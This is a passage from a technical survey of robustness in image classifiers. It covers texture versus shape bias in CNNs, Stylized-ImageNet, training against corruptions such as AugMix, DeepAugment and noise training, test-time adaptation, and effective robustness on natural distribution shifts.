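An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. If S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture,

shape bias = S / (S + T).

Suppose a network labels 200 of the 1,200 conflict pictures by shape, 600 by texture, and 400 as something else. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600), or 25%. The other 400 answers do not count. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later criticised this and several other features of the test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

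| | Shape bias (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

All four networks chose texture more often than shape, but AlexNet, the least accurate of them on ImageNet, came fairly close to an even split. Geirhos and colleagues also found a similar bias in much deeper, wider and smaller networks, and in a ResNet-101 trained on photographs from Open Images instead of ImageNet.

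They ran two more versions with new participants to check that people had not simply guessed what the experimenters wanted. Ten people told to answer by shape gave almost the same results as the original group. Ten others, told to ignore shape and answer by texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. People apparently find shape hard to ignore in these pictures, at least when they have only a fifth of a second to look.

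A last control used silhouettes filled with another category's texture, much like those of Baker and colleagues. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues considered these pictures harder to interpret, because cutting a texture to an object's outline does not separate the two cues cleanly. Still, the weaker bias is consistent with Baker and colleagues' nearly even result and suggests that the exact percentages depend a good deal on how the experimenter combines shape and texture.

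### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learn to prefer texture because of the training task. BagNets had shown that local features are enough to label most ImageNet photographs, so a network can do well in training without learning anything harder.

To test this, they made a version of ImageNet in which texture doesn't help to predict the class. Each photograph kept its label and main contours but was given the style of a painting chosen at random, regardless of the label, from a collection of 79,434. One lemur might look like a watercolour and the next like a mosaic. A network that continued to rely on fur would get most of its training pictures wrong, so training would push it towards features that remain after the change of style.

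The original method adjusts pixels step by step and would have taken far too long to repaint more than a million photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues used a faster one called AdaIN, from *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). AdaIN rescales each filter's responses to the photograph so that their mean and variance match those for the painting, and a second network turns the result back into a picture. Because the test pictures were made with the original method, a network also could not do well on the test merely by learning AdaIN's quirks.

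The BagNets provided a check on whether local information still sufficed.

| Top-5 accuracy (%) | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized | Trained and tested on Stylized | Trained on Stylized, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

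The BagNet with the smallest patches fell from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% on the stylized version, while ResNet-50 lost only 14 points. So networks that combine information over longer distances have an advantage on the new dataset, but some local cues remain. A network limited to 33-pixel patches put the correct label in its top five for nearly half of the stylized pictures, presumably because stylization leaves pieces of contour intact.

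Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture, so a CNN can learn to favour shape if it is trained on pictures that require it. This answered part of the question that Baker and colleagues had left open, although a high shape bias on the test pictures does not show that the network represents global shape.

### Accuracy, detection and corruption

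Geirhos and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50. They trained the first on ordinary ImageNet, the second on the stylized version, and the third on both together. They also trained the fourth on both, then trained it further on ordinary photographs. To test object detection, they used each network inside Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Detection score on Pascal VOC (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C (%, lower is better) |
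|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training only on stylized pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points, to 60.2%. Even that figure may partly reflect earlier training on ordinary photographs, since Geirhos and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet. Training on stylized and ordinary pictures together lowered accuracy much less, and further training on ordinary photographs brought it slightly above the original level.

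The fourth network's detection score rose by more than four points. Geirhos and colleagues thought this made sense, because a detector has to draw boxes that fit the outlines of objects. But the network trained only on stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81% and detected objects no better than the ordinary network.

Training on both datasets also gave the best results on corrupted images, with an mCE of 69.3%, a figure Hendrycks and Dietterich also reported. It lowered the error on all of the 15 corruptions except brightness and zoom blur, even though none of them had appeared in training. By contrast, the group had earlier found that training on one kind of noise did not help with another.

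Training only on stylized pictures barely changed the mCE. The network improved on all three kinds of noise but did much worse on JPEG compression (89.3% against 76.8%), brightness (79.0% against 56.6%) and defocus blur (88.8% against 74.7%).

Like the ordinary ResNet-50, this network mislabels about 61% of the corrupted pictures. It looks more robust if we measure how much the error rate rises from clean to corrupted pictures, which is 21 percentage points for this network and 37 for the ordinary one. The rise is smaller because this network's error on clean pictures was already much higher.

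Geirhos and colleagues also reused the distorted pictures and human scores from their earlier study. The network trained on stylized pictures beat the ordinary one on almost every distortion and came close to human accuracy on several. They suggested that blur was the exception because the paintings had added a lot of fine detail to the training pictures, and the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

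### What followed from the conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs tend to classify objects by local texture, whereas people use global shape. They attributed the networks' bias to the training data rather than the architecture. They also argued that the gains in robustness came from a shape-based representation, a causal claim that later experiments tested. They proposed that people cope so well with distorted pictures because they rely on shape.

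Their experiment measured a preference: when shape and texture point to different categories, the networks usually classify by texture. They end with the broader claim that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". That claim concerns ordinary photographs, where a cat's outline comes with a cat's fur, and the conflict test does not measure what a network would do with such photographs if one of the cues were missing.

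A network could have a shape bias of 0% and still recognize objects by shape alone. Suppose that it adds up evidence, and that a typical photograph gives the correct category three points for texture and two for shape. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin then gives "elephant" three points and "cat" two, so the network answers "elephant". The same happens in every other conflict picture, which makes its shape bias 0%. But if the cat's fur is removed and no other texture replaces it, "cat" gets two points and every other category gets none, and the network answers "cat".

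Baker and colleagues had warned that a network may capture shape without showing it, because other information usually outweighs shape. They called this the latency problem.

Other evidence suggested that networks need texture, but each piece had a weakness. Networks did badly on silhouettes and edge drawings, which lack texture but also look unlike the training photographs. ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy fell from 92.9% on ordinary pictures to 16.4% on stylized ones, but stylizing adds misleading textures as well as removing the right ones. The BagNet results are evidence only that local features can be enough to classify images.

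It was also unclear whether "texture" was the right word. A flamingo's beak and the claw of a hammer each fit into a small patch, but most people would call them shapes. The three papers agree more about CNNs' heavy dependence on local information than about whether that information is texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, later measured the networks' reliance on each cue by suppressing one at a time, and concluded that they depend mainly on local shape.

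## Training against corruptions and how far it carries, from 2019

Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on one kind of noise did not help with another, but they later lowered the error on most of ImageNet-C's corruptions by adding stylized pictures to the training set. So augmentation could help with corruptions that a network had never seen, but nobody could predict which ones, and it could make the network worse on others. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reported that training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but lowered it considerably on pictures with fog or reduced contrast.

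### Coarse and fine detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues explained this trade-off in terms of spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency stripes carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while high-frequency stripes a few pixels wide carry fine detail. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave.

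Photographs have most of their strength in low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures the photograph mainly at the high ones. Many kinds of blur remove high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes act mostly on low ones.

A network can learn to classify pictures from either low or high frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with most frequencies removed. Accuracy on ImageNet was above 30% with only low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, and about 50% with only high frequencies, which carry fine detail that people can hardly see. Ordinary training doesn't favour either kind of information as long as both predict the label.

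Yin and colleagues looked for a network's weak frequencies by adding one wave at a time to the test pictures, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate. They plotted the results as a heat map, with the broadest waves in the centre and the finest at the edges. An ordinary ResNet-50 stayed accurate only when the added waves were broad. After training with Gaussian noise, it also stayed accurate with much finer waves, but did somewhat worse with the very broadest.

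The accuracies on individual corruptions show the same trade-off. Of the two filtered networks in this table, one received pictures without high frequencies and the other received pictures without the very lowest frequencies.

| ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Trained with Gaussian noise | High frequencies removed | Lowest frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
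| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |

(The corruptions are those of ImageNet-C, but without the JPEG compression of the published files, which lowers accuracy further.)

Noise training raised accuracy on noise by 25 points and lowered it on fog by 10. Removing high frequencies also raised accuracy on blur and lowered it on fog, while removing the lowest frequencies did the reverse. The filtering results fit the frequency explanation well, because the filters change only which frequencies the network can use.

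Training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse at handling fog, although fog is also mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because photographs carry so much of their information at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that two patterns can have the same strength at every frequency and still look quite different, depending on how their waves line up. The Fourier account is therefore more useful for explaining the side effects of noise training than for preventing them.

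The last column of the table suggests that a more practical answer is to train on a variety of image operations. AutoAugment is a mixture of such operations, chosen by an automatic search to improve accuracy on clean pictures. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast operations because these appear in the test. It still did better than ordinary training on every corruption they applied to CIFAR-10 except pixelation. On ImageNet it also did slightly worse on zoom blur.

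Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that which frequencies a network is most sensitive to depends on its training data, training method and architecture.

### Noise training, done carefully

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) showed that training with plain Gaussian noise works much better than earlier results had suggested. They continued training a ResNet-50 that others had trained on ImageNet. In every batch, they left half of the images clean and added noise to the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

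| Further training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Same, without the three noise types (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 77 |
| Stylized and ordinary pictures | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 69 |
| Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C's five strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65 |
| Gaussian noise at strength 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 64 |
| Learned noise | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 63 |
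| Learned noise and stylized pictures | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 | 61 |

Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so the fourth column is the fairer measure. The gain from noise of strength 0.5 is about 5 points in that column, compared with 10 overall. The three noise types account for more than half of the overall improvement.

Noise training still transferred to blur, weather and digital corruptions, raising accuracy on them by 5 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy fell by only 2 points on fog and did not change on contrast, so the trade-off that Yin and colleagues described was much milder here. Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure of noise training partly to the use of far stronger noise. That may not be the full explanation, since their own best setting exceeds the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). Keeping half the training images clean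 probably helped too.

The learned noise came from a second, small network, the generator, which turned random numbers into a noise pattern of fixed total strength. The two networks were trained in turn, the generator to produce patterns that made the classifier fail and the classifier to cope with them. One version of the generator treated every pixel separately. Another let neighbouring pixels influence each other, which produced small clumps rather like snowflakes and raised accuracy on snow from 33% to 39%. The classifier also had to be trained on patterns from earlier stages. Without this it lost its robustness to them, and accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower.

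By contrast, adversarial training made networks less robust to corruptions. This method, the usual defence against adversarial attacks, trains a network on images that have each been altered to fool it. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. A ResNet-152 trained this way scored 4.6% on fog, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary one. Yin and colleagues had found that adversarial training, like training on noise, makes networks rely more on low-frequency information.

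### AugMix

In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) varied pictures by combining many simple operations, such as rotating, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of brightness levels). They left out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, as well as noise and blur, to keep the training operations separate from the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

AugMix makes a new picture in four steps:

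1. It builds three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations at random strengths.
2. It applies each chain separately to the original picture.
3. It blends the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. It blends this mixture with the original, again with a random weight.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, and the three chains change it to 60, 140 and 120. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is 96. If the original then gets a weight of 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 96 = 97.6.

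Blending in the original picture keeps the result close to it, whereas a long chain of operations alone can make the picture unrecognisable. The mixtures still vary a great deal from one draw to the next.

The second half of the method is a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different answers to versions of the same picture. AugMix makes two new versions of each photograph. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for the original and the two versions, and let M be their average. Training minimises

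L(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂), where JS = [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)] / 3.

L is the usual classification loss on the original image, whose label is y, and λ sets the weight of the consistency term. KL(p, M) is the sum over classes of p × ln(p / M), which is zero when p equals M and grows as the two move further apart.

For example, in a problem with only two classes, bus and truck, the network might give "bus" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for both new versions, an average of 0.7. The three KL terms are then about 0.116, 0.023 and 0.023, and JS is about 0.05. The network can reduce this penalty only by making the three predictions more alike. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label.

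To separate the contributions, the experimenters measured errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Training | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 |
| One random chain | 17.0 |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 |
| Blended chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 |

Most of the improvement came from random variety alone.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, and clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Predicted labels also flipped less often on ImageNet-P's slowly changing sequences, with the flip rate dropping from 57.2% to 37.4%. The 80.6% baseline is higher than the usual 76.7% because the experimenters trained their own network. Rusak and colleagues measured an mCE of 65% when they tested the published AugMix network, so differences of a few points between papers may come from training details.

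In the same comparison, AugMix had 48.3% accuracy on all of ImageNet-C, slightly below the noise-trained network. Without the noise types, it had 50.4%, about 3 points above that network. Rusak and colleagues also point out that posterized pictures, which AugMix uses in training, look somewhat like pictures with heavy JPEG compression, which is one of the test corruptions. The training operations were therefore less distinct from the test corruptions than intended.

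### DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, produced stranger distortions by disrupting neural networks as they processed photographs. They used two networks that output pictures, one built for compressing images and the other for enlarging small ones. A program randomly set some of each network's internal values to zero, reversed their signs or scrambled them in other ways. The resulting pictures were still recognisable, but had odd colours, smears and textures that no standard image operation would produce. The researchers trained the classifier on these pictures together with the originals.

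DeepAugment alone gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 60.4%, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6%. The combination presumably helps because the two methods distort images in different ways. The choice of network used to distort the images seems to matter little, since untrained networks with random connections also produced useful distortions.

However, more distortion is not always better. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared how many of the training pictures produced by several methods stay close to the originals. Every method that produced some close pictures improved overall robustness, while a style-transfer method that produced none did not. Similarly, Stylized-ImageNet had lowered the mCE only when combined with ordinary photographs.

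### Recalculating averages at test time

All these methods finish before the network is tested on corrupted pictures. Test-time adaptation changes the network during testing, using the test pictures but not their labels.

The simplest version relies on batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 and many other CNNs apply after each convolution. This step subtracts a filter's average response from each of its responses and divides the result by their standard deviation. During training, the network computes the average and standard deviation from the current batch of pictures. At test time, it normally uses fixed values stored from training.

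Corruption can make the stored average and standard deviation wrong. Suppose a filter's responses to clean photographs have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and it responds to a wheel with 14. Normalisation turns this into (14 − 10) / 4 = 1. In fog, the filter's responses are weaker and vary less, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wheel produces 7. Normalising with the stored values gives (7 − 10) / 4 = −0.75, so later layers receive a negative value instead of the usual positive one. Using the average and standard deviation from the foggy pictures gives (7 − 6) / 1 = 1, the same as for the clean photograph.

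*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) applied this correction to ImageNet-C. A few pictures give only a rough estimate of the new average, so the method combines it with the stored one:

average used = [N / (N + n)] × stored average + [n / (N + n)] × test average.

Here n is the number of test pictures, and N sets how much weight the training data gets. With N = 16 and n = 48, the test pictures get three quarters of the weight. The standard deviation comes from a similar combination of variances.

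This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2% without retraining, about as much as the best noise training did. It lowered the mCE of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6% to 45.4%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reported large gains from the same idea.

These scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because a network given many pictures with the same corruption together has information that a network labelling one picture at a time lacks. The correction also depends on what is in the batch. If half of the pictures are foggy and half are noisy, their average fits neither group. If all of them show polar bears, the average reflects white fur as well as any corruption. Most vision transformers normalise within each picture instead, so they have no stored batch averages to correct.

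### Making the network more certain

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) goes further and trains the network on the test pictures. These have no labels, so it minimises the entropy of the network's predictions, which is −1 times the sum over classes of p × ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to a class. Entropy is high when the probability is spread across classes. Two classes with probabilities of 0.5 each give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The only parameters Tent adjusts are the scale and offset that each normalisation step applies to its result.

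This adjustment makes the network more confident in the answers it already tends to give. It can pull uncertain pictures towards the correct class if most of those answers are right, but it strengthens the mistakes if most are wrong. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, measured both effects in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

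| CLIP, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C, unadapted | With Tent | Corrupted CIFAR-10, unadapted | With Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.1 | 5.2 | 37.9 | 15.4 |
| Frosted glass blur | 15.3 | 19.3 | 40.9 | 21.5 |
| Defocus blur | 23.3 | 25.3 | 71.7 | 81.4 |
| Contrast | 17.3 | 22.5 | 62.4 | 80.7 |
| Average of 15 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 61.2 | 61.9 |

The average hardly changes because large gains and losses nearly cancel out. On CIFAR-10, Tent helped mostly where CLIP was already fairly accurate, but on ImageNet-C it also helped with some corruptions on which CLIP did badly. Zeng and colleagues' method, which first brings the image features closer to those of the class descriptions, averaged 32.2% on ImageNet-C, the best in their comparison.

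Greater certainty is also a problem when someone relies on the network's confidence scores. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, applied Tent to CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise and tracked the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap tripled over the run, although the type of corruption stayed the same.

Most of these experiments present one corruption at a time. A car may drive from snow into rain and then into darkness, and its software gets no signal when the conditions change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many methods proposed for this situation since 2022. In this setting, the network processes each batch once, without labels and usually without access to its original training data.

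The survey describes the dangers of error accumulation, in which early mistakes become the training signal for later updates, and catastrophic forgetting, in which the network gradually loses abilities it had before deployment. To limit these problems, some methods periodically restore part of the original parameters, and others use a slowly changing copy of the network to supply the training signal. Forgetting particularly complicates safety testing, because the network in use is no longer the one its developers checked.

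### Corruptions unlike the training pictures

Augmentation methods made quick progress on ImageNet-C, but researchers had developed them with that benchmark in mind. *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tested how much of the progress depended on its specific set of corruptions.

"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" (2021) describes each change to a picture by the shift it causes in a neural network's internal features. It measures the distance from a corruption to the closest of many random examples of an augmentation. It uses the closest example instead of the average because a varied method like AugMix may only occasionally produce something that resembles motion blur, and this may be enough for the network to learn from. Networks trained with an augmentation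 tended to do better on a corruption when this distance was smaller.

They then built a new dataset, ImageNet-C̄, from corruptions that were far from ImageNet-C's by this measure, such as sparkles and checkerboard patterns. Recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on it. The methods still helped somewhat, but their ImageNet-C scores had overstated how well they would handle a truly unfamiliar corruption.

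An experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this view. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on all available corruptions except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise was 90%, compared with 54% for an ordinary network, but the training set included shot noise and speckle noise, which are similar to impulse noise. Accuracy on fog, which had no close match in the training set, rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although there was less room for improvement. The two noises tested by Geirhos and colleagues suggest that similarity may not be the same for a network as for a person.

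### Fog that knows how far away things are

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, added the depth that ImageNet-C's fog lacks, using the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. The standard optical model of fog is

colour in the picture = t × colour of the object + (1 − t) × colour of the fog, with t = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. If β is 0.05 per metre, a bus 10 metres away keeps about 61% of its own colour, while a building 60 metres away keeps about 5%.

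In a real photograph, how blurred an object looks depends partly on its distance from the camera. A lens focused on a bus leaves a building far behind it out of focus, and a camera moving sideways blurs nearby objects more than distant ones. ImageNet-C's defocus and motion blur apply the same filter to the whole picture, whatever the distance of the objects in it.

Three-dimensional scans supply the distances for some datasets. ImageNet has no scans, so a neural network must estimate the distances from each photograph, and its errors affect the corruption. The corrupted images are more consistent with physics than those in ImageNet-C, but they are still synthetic.

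### Effective robustness

Testing on real photographs avoids the problem of simulation. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on synthetic changes and on natural shifts, meaning new, unaltered photographs. One such collection was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

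Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on new photographs too, so a higher score on the new photographs may reflect only better general accuracy. To account for this, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve relating ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on the new photographs. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy the curve predicts from its ImageNet score.

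Suppose that ordinary models always score 12 points lower on the new photographs than on ImageNet. The four models below are invented.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | New photographs (%) | Predicted (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 75 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| B, ordinary but larger | 80 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| C, like A with special training | 75 | 67 | 63 | +4 |
| D, like A with other special training | 65 | 57 | 53 | +4 |

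Model B is the best choice for labelling the new photographs, although it has no effective robustness. D has as much effective robustness as C, but it is less accurate than A on both collections. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the special training changes a model's accuracy on the new photographs. It is +4 for C and −6 for D. A useful repair should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

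Methods that helped against synthetic corruptions gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, and a model's robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted its robustness on new photographs. The main exceptions were models trained on much larger datasets, but even these did not improve on every shift.

ImageNetV2 may have been a weak test of robustness. Models score 11 to 14 points lower on it than on ImageNet, but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes most of the drop to statistical bias in how ImageNetV2's makers selected pictures. Correcting for that bias reduced the drop to about 3.6 points.

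### Paintings, blurry photographs and French shops

*The Many Faces of Robustness* was partly a reply to Taori and colleagues. Its main new test, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, shown as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, tattoos and other renditions. People made all of these renditions, so they are not synthetic corruptions of ImageNet photographs.

| Error (%) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet photographs, same 200 classes | Difference |
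|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 63.9 | 7.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 58.7 | 6.8 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 62.1 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| With AugMix | 58.9 | 7.1 | 51.8 |
| With stylized pictures | 58.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| With DeepAugment | 57.8 | 7.5 | 50.3 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 8.0 | 45.2 |
| With training against pixel adjustments | 68.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |

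DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by more than 10 points and barely changed it on ordinary photographs. This contradicts the claim that augmentation can't help outside synthetic tests. The network trained against pixel adjustments has the smallest difference in error between the two collections, but only because it does so much worse on ordinary photographs, like model D above.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the web and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. This supports using ImageNet-C's blur as a stand-in for real blur, but it isn't evidence about the benchmark's fog or snow.

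The improvements did not extend to two other natural shifts. On shopfront images from Google Street View, networks trained on pictures from North America had an error of 27.2% on North American shopfronts and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographs that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the garment was hidden, augmentation brought small gains, about as large as those on ordinary test pictures.

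The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Augmentation mostly changes colours, textures and fine detail, which also change when someone paints a lighthouse or photographs it out of focus. A French pharmacy differs from an American one in its architecture and signs, and none of these methods adds such differences to the training pictures.

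## What makes a model prefer shape, and whether it helps, from 2020

DeepAugment and AugMix make colour and fine detail less reliable during training, much as stylized pictures do, so they might also make a network rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues had claimed that the texture bias of CNNs comes from the training data and that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust. Later studies tested both claims, mostly with the original cue-conflict pictures. They used shape bias to measure how much a network prefers shape, but other researchers questioned that measure from 2022 onwards.

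### Learning shape from conflicting pictures

If the design of CNNs caused their texture bias, shape should be harder for them to learn than texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, labelled by either shape or texture.

In one set of pictures, a large letter was made of many small copies of another letter, such as an H built from Fs. The large letter counted as the shape and the small one as the texture, so identifying either was equally hard in principle. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training time to learn the large letter.

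CNNs can therefore learn shape easily when the labels require it. Hermann and colleagues then examined how developers train networks on ImageNet to look for the cause of the bias.

### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

Standard training uses a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it. A small crop of a cat usually contains fur but rarely the whole outline, so fur predicts the label more reliably than the outline does. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, shape bias rose in all four CNNs they tested. ResNet-50's rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

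They also tried altering half of the training pictures. Adding noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, distorting colour to 25.8% and blurring to 25.2%. Rotating pictures by quarter turns had no effect (19.4%). Combining the changes that raised shape bias raised it further. Each row of this table adds one change to those above it.

| ResNet-50, all figures in % | Shape bias | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
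|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Changes to 75% of pictures, not 50% | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

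(The sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes.)

A CNN can thus learn to prefer shape without any stylized pictures. The last three steps lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by several points, but a higher shape bias does not always come with lower accuracy. Hermann and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 for much longer with random crops, colour distortion and blur, and it had a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%.

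### Training objective

Networks trained to tell apart ImageNet's 120 dog breeds may learn to rely on fur texture, so Hermann and colleagues also tested networks that had learned their features without class labels. They froze these features and trained only a final classifier on ImageNet.

A ResNet-50 trained to tell whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for a network trained on labels. It answered by shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%). Its shape bias was higher because it answered by texture less often (29.8% against 48.2%). Answers that matched neither shape nor texture made up most of the difference.

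SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to differently altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%. The long-trained network with a shape bias of 40.4% was trained with the same alterations, but on ordinary labels. The alterations therefore seem to explain SimCLR's higher shape bias better than the absence of labels does.

### Architecture

Architecture had a smaller effect. Among 16 accurate networks trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%, no higher than those of ordinary CNNs.

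Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, which transformers use to exchange information between positions, also made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%). However, each position in this network could attend only to a neighbourhood seven positions wide.

A network's shape bias may depend more on the distance over which it combines information than on whether it uses convolution or attention. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) describes RepLKNet, a CNN with very large filters. RepLKNet had a much higher shape bias than Swin, a transformer in which patches exchange information only within local windows. A version of RepLKNet with filters three positions wide had about the same shape bias as ResNet-152.

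*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that CLIP models built on ResNets have a much lower shape bias than those built on vision transformers.

### Shape information that goes unused

Baker and colleagues had warned that a network may capture shape without showing it in its answers. To check for this, Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained two linear classifiers on their internal features, one to identify the shape in a cue-conflict picture and the other the texture.

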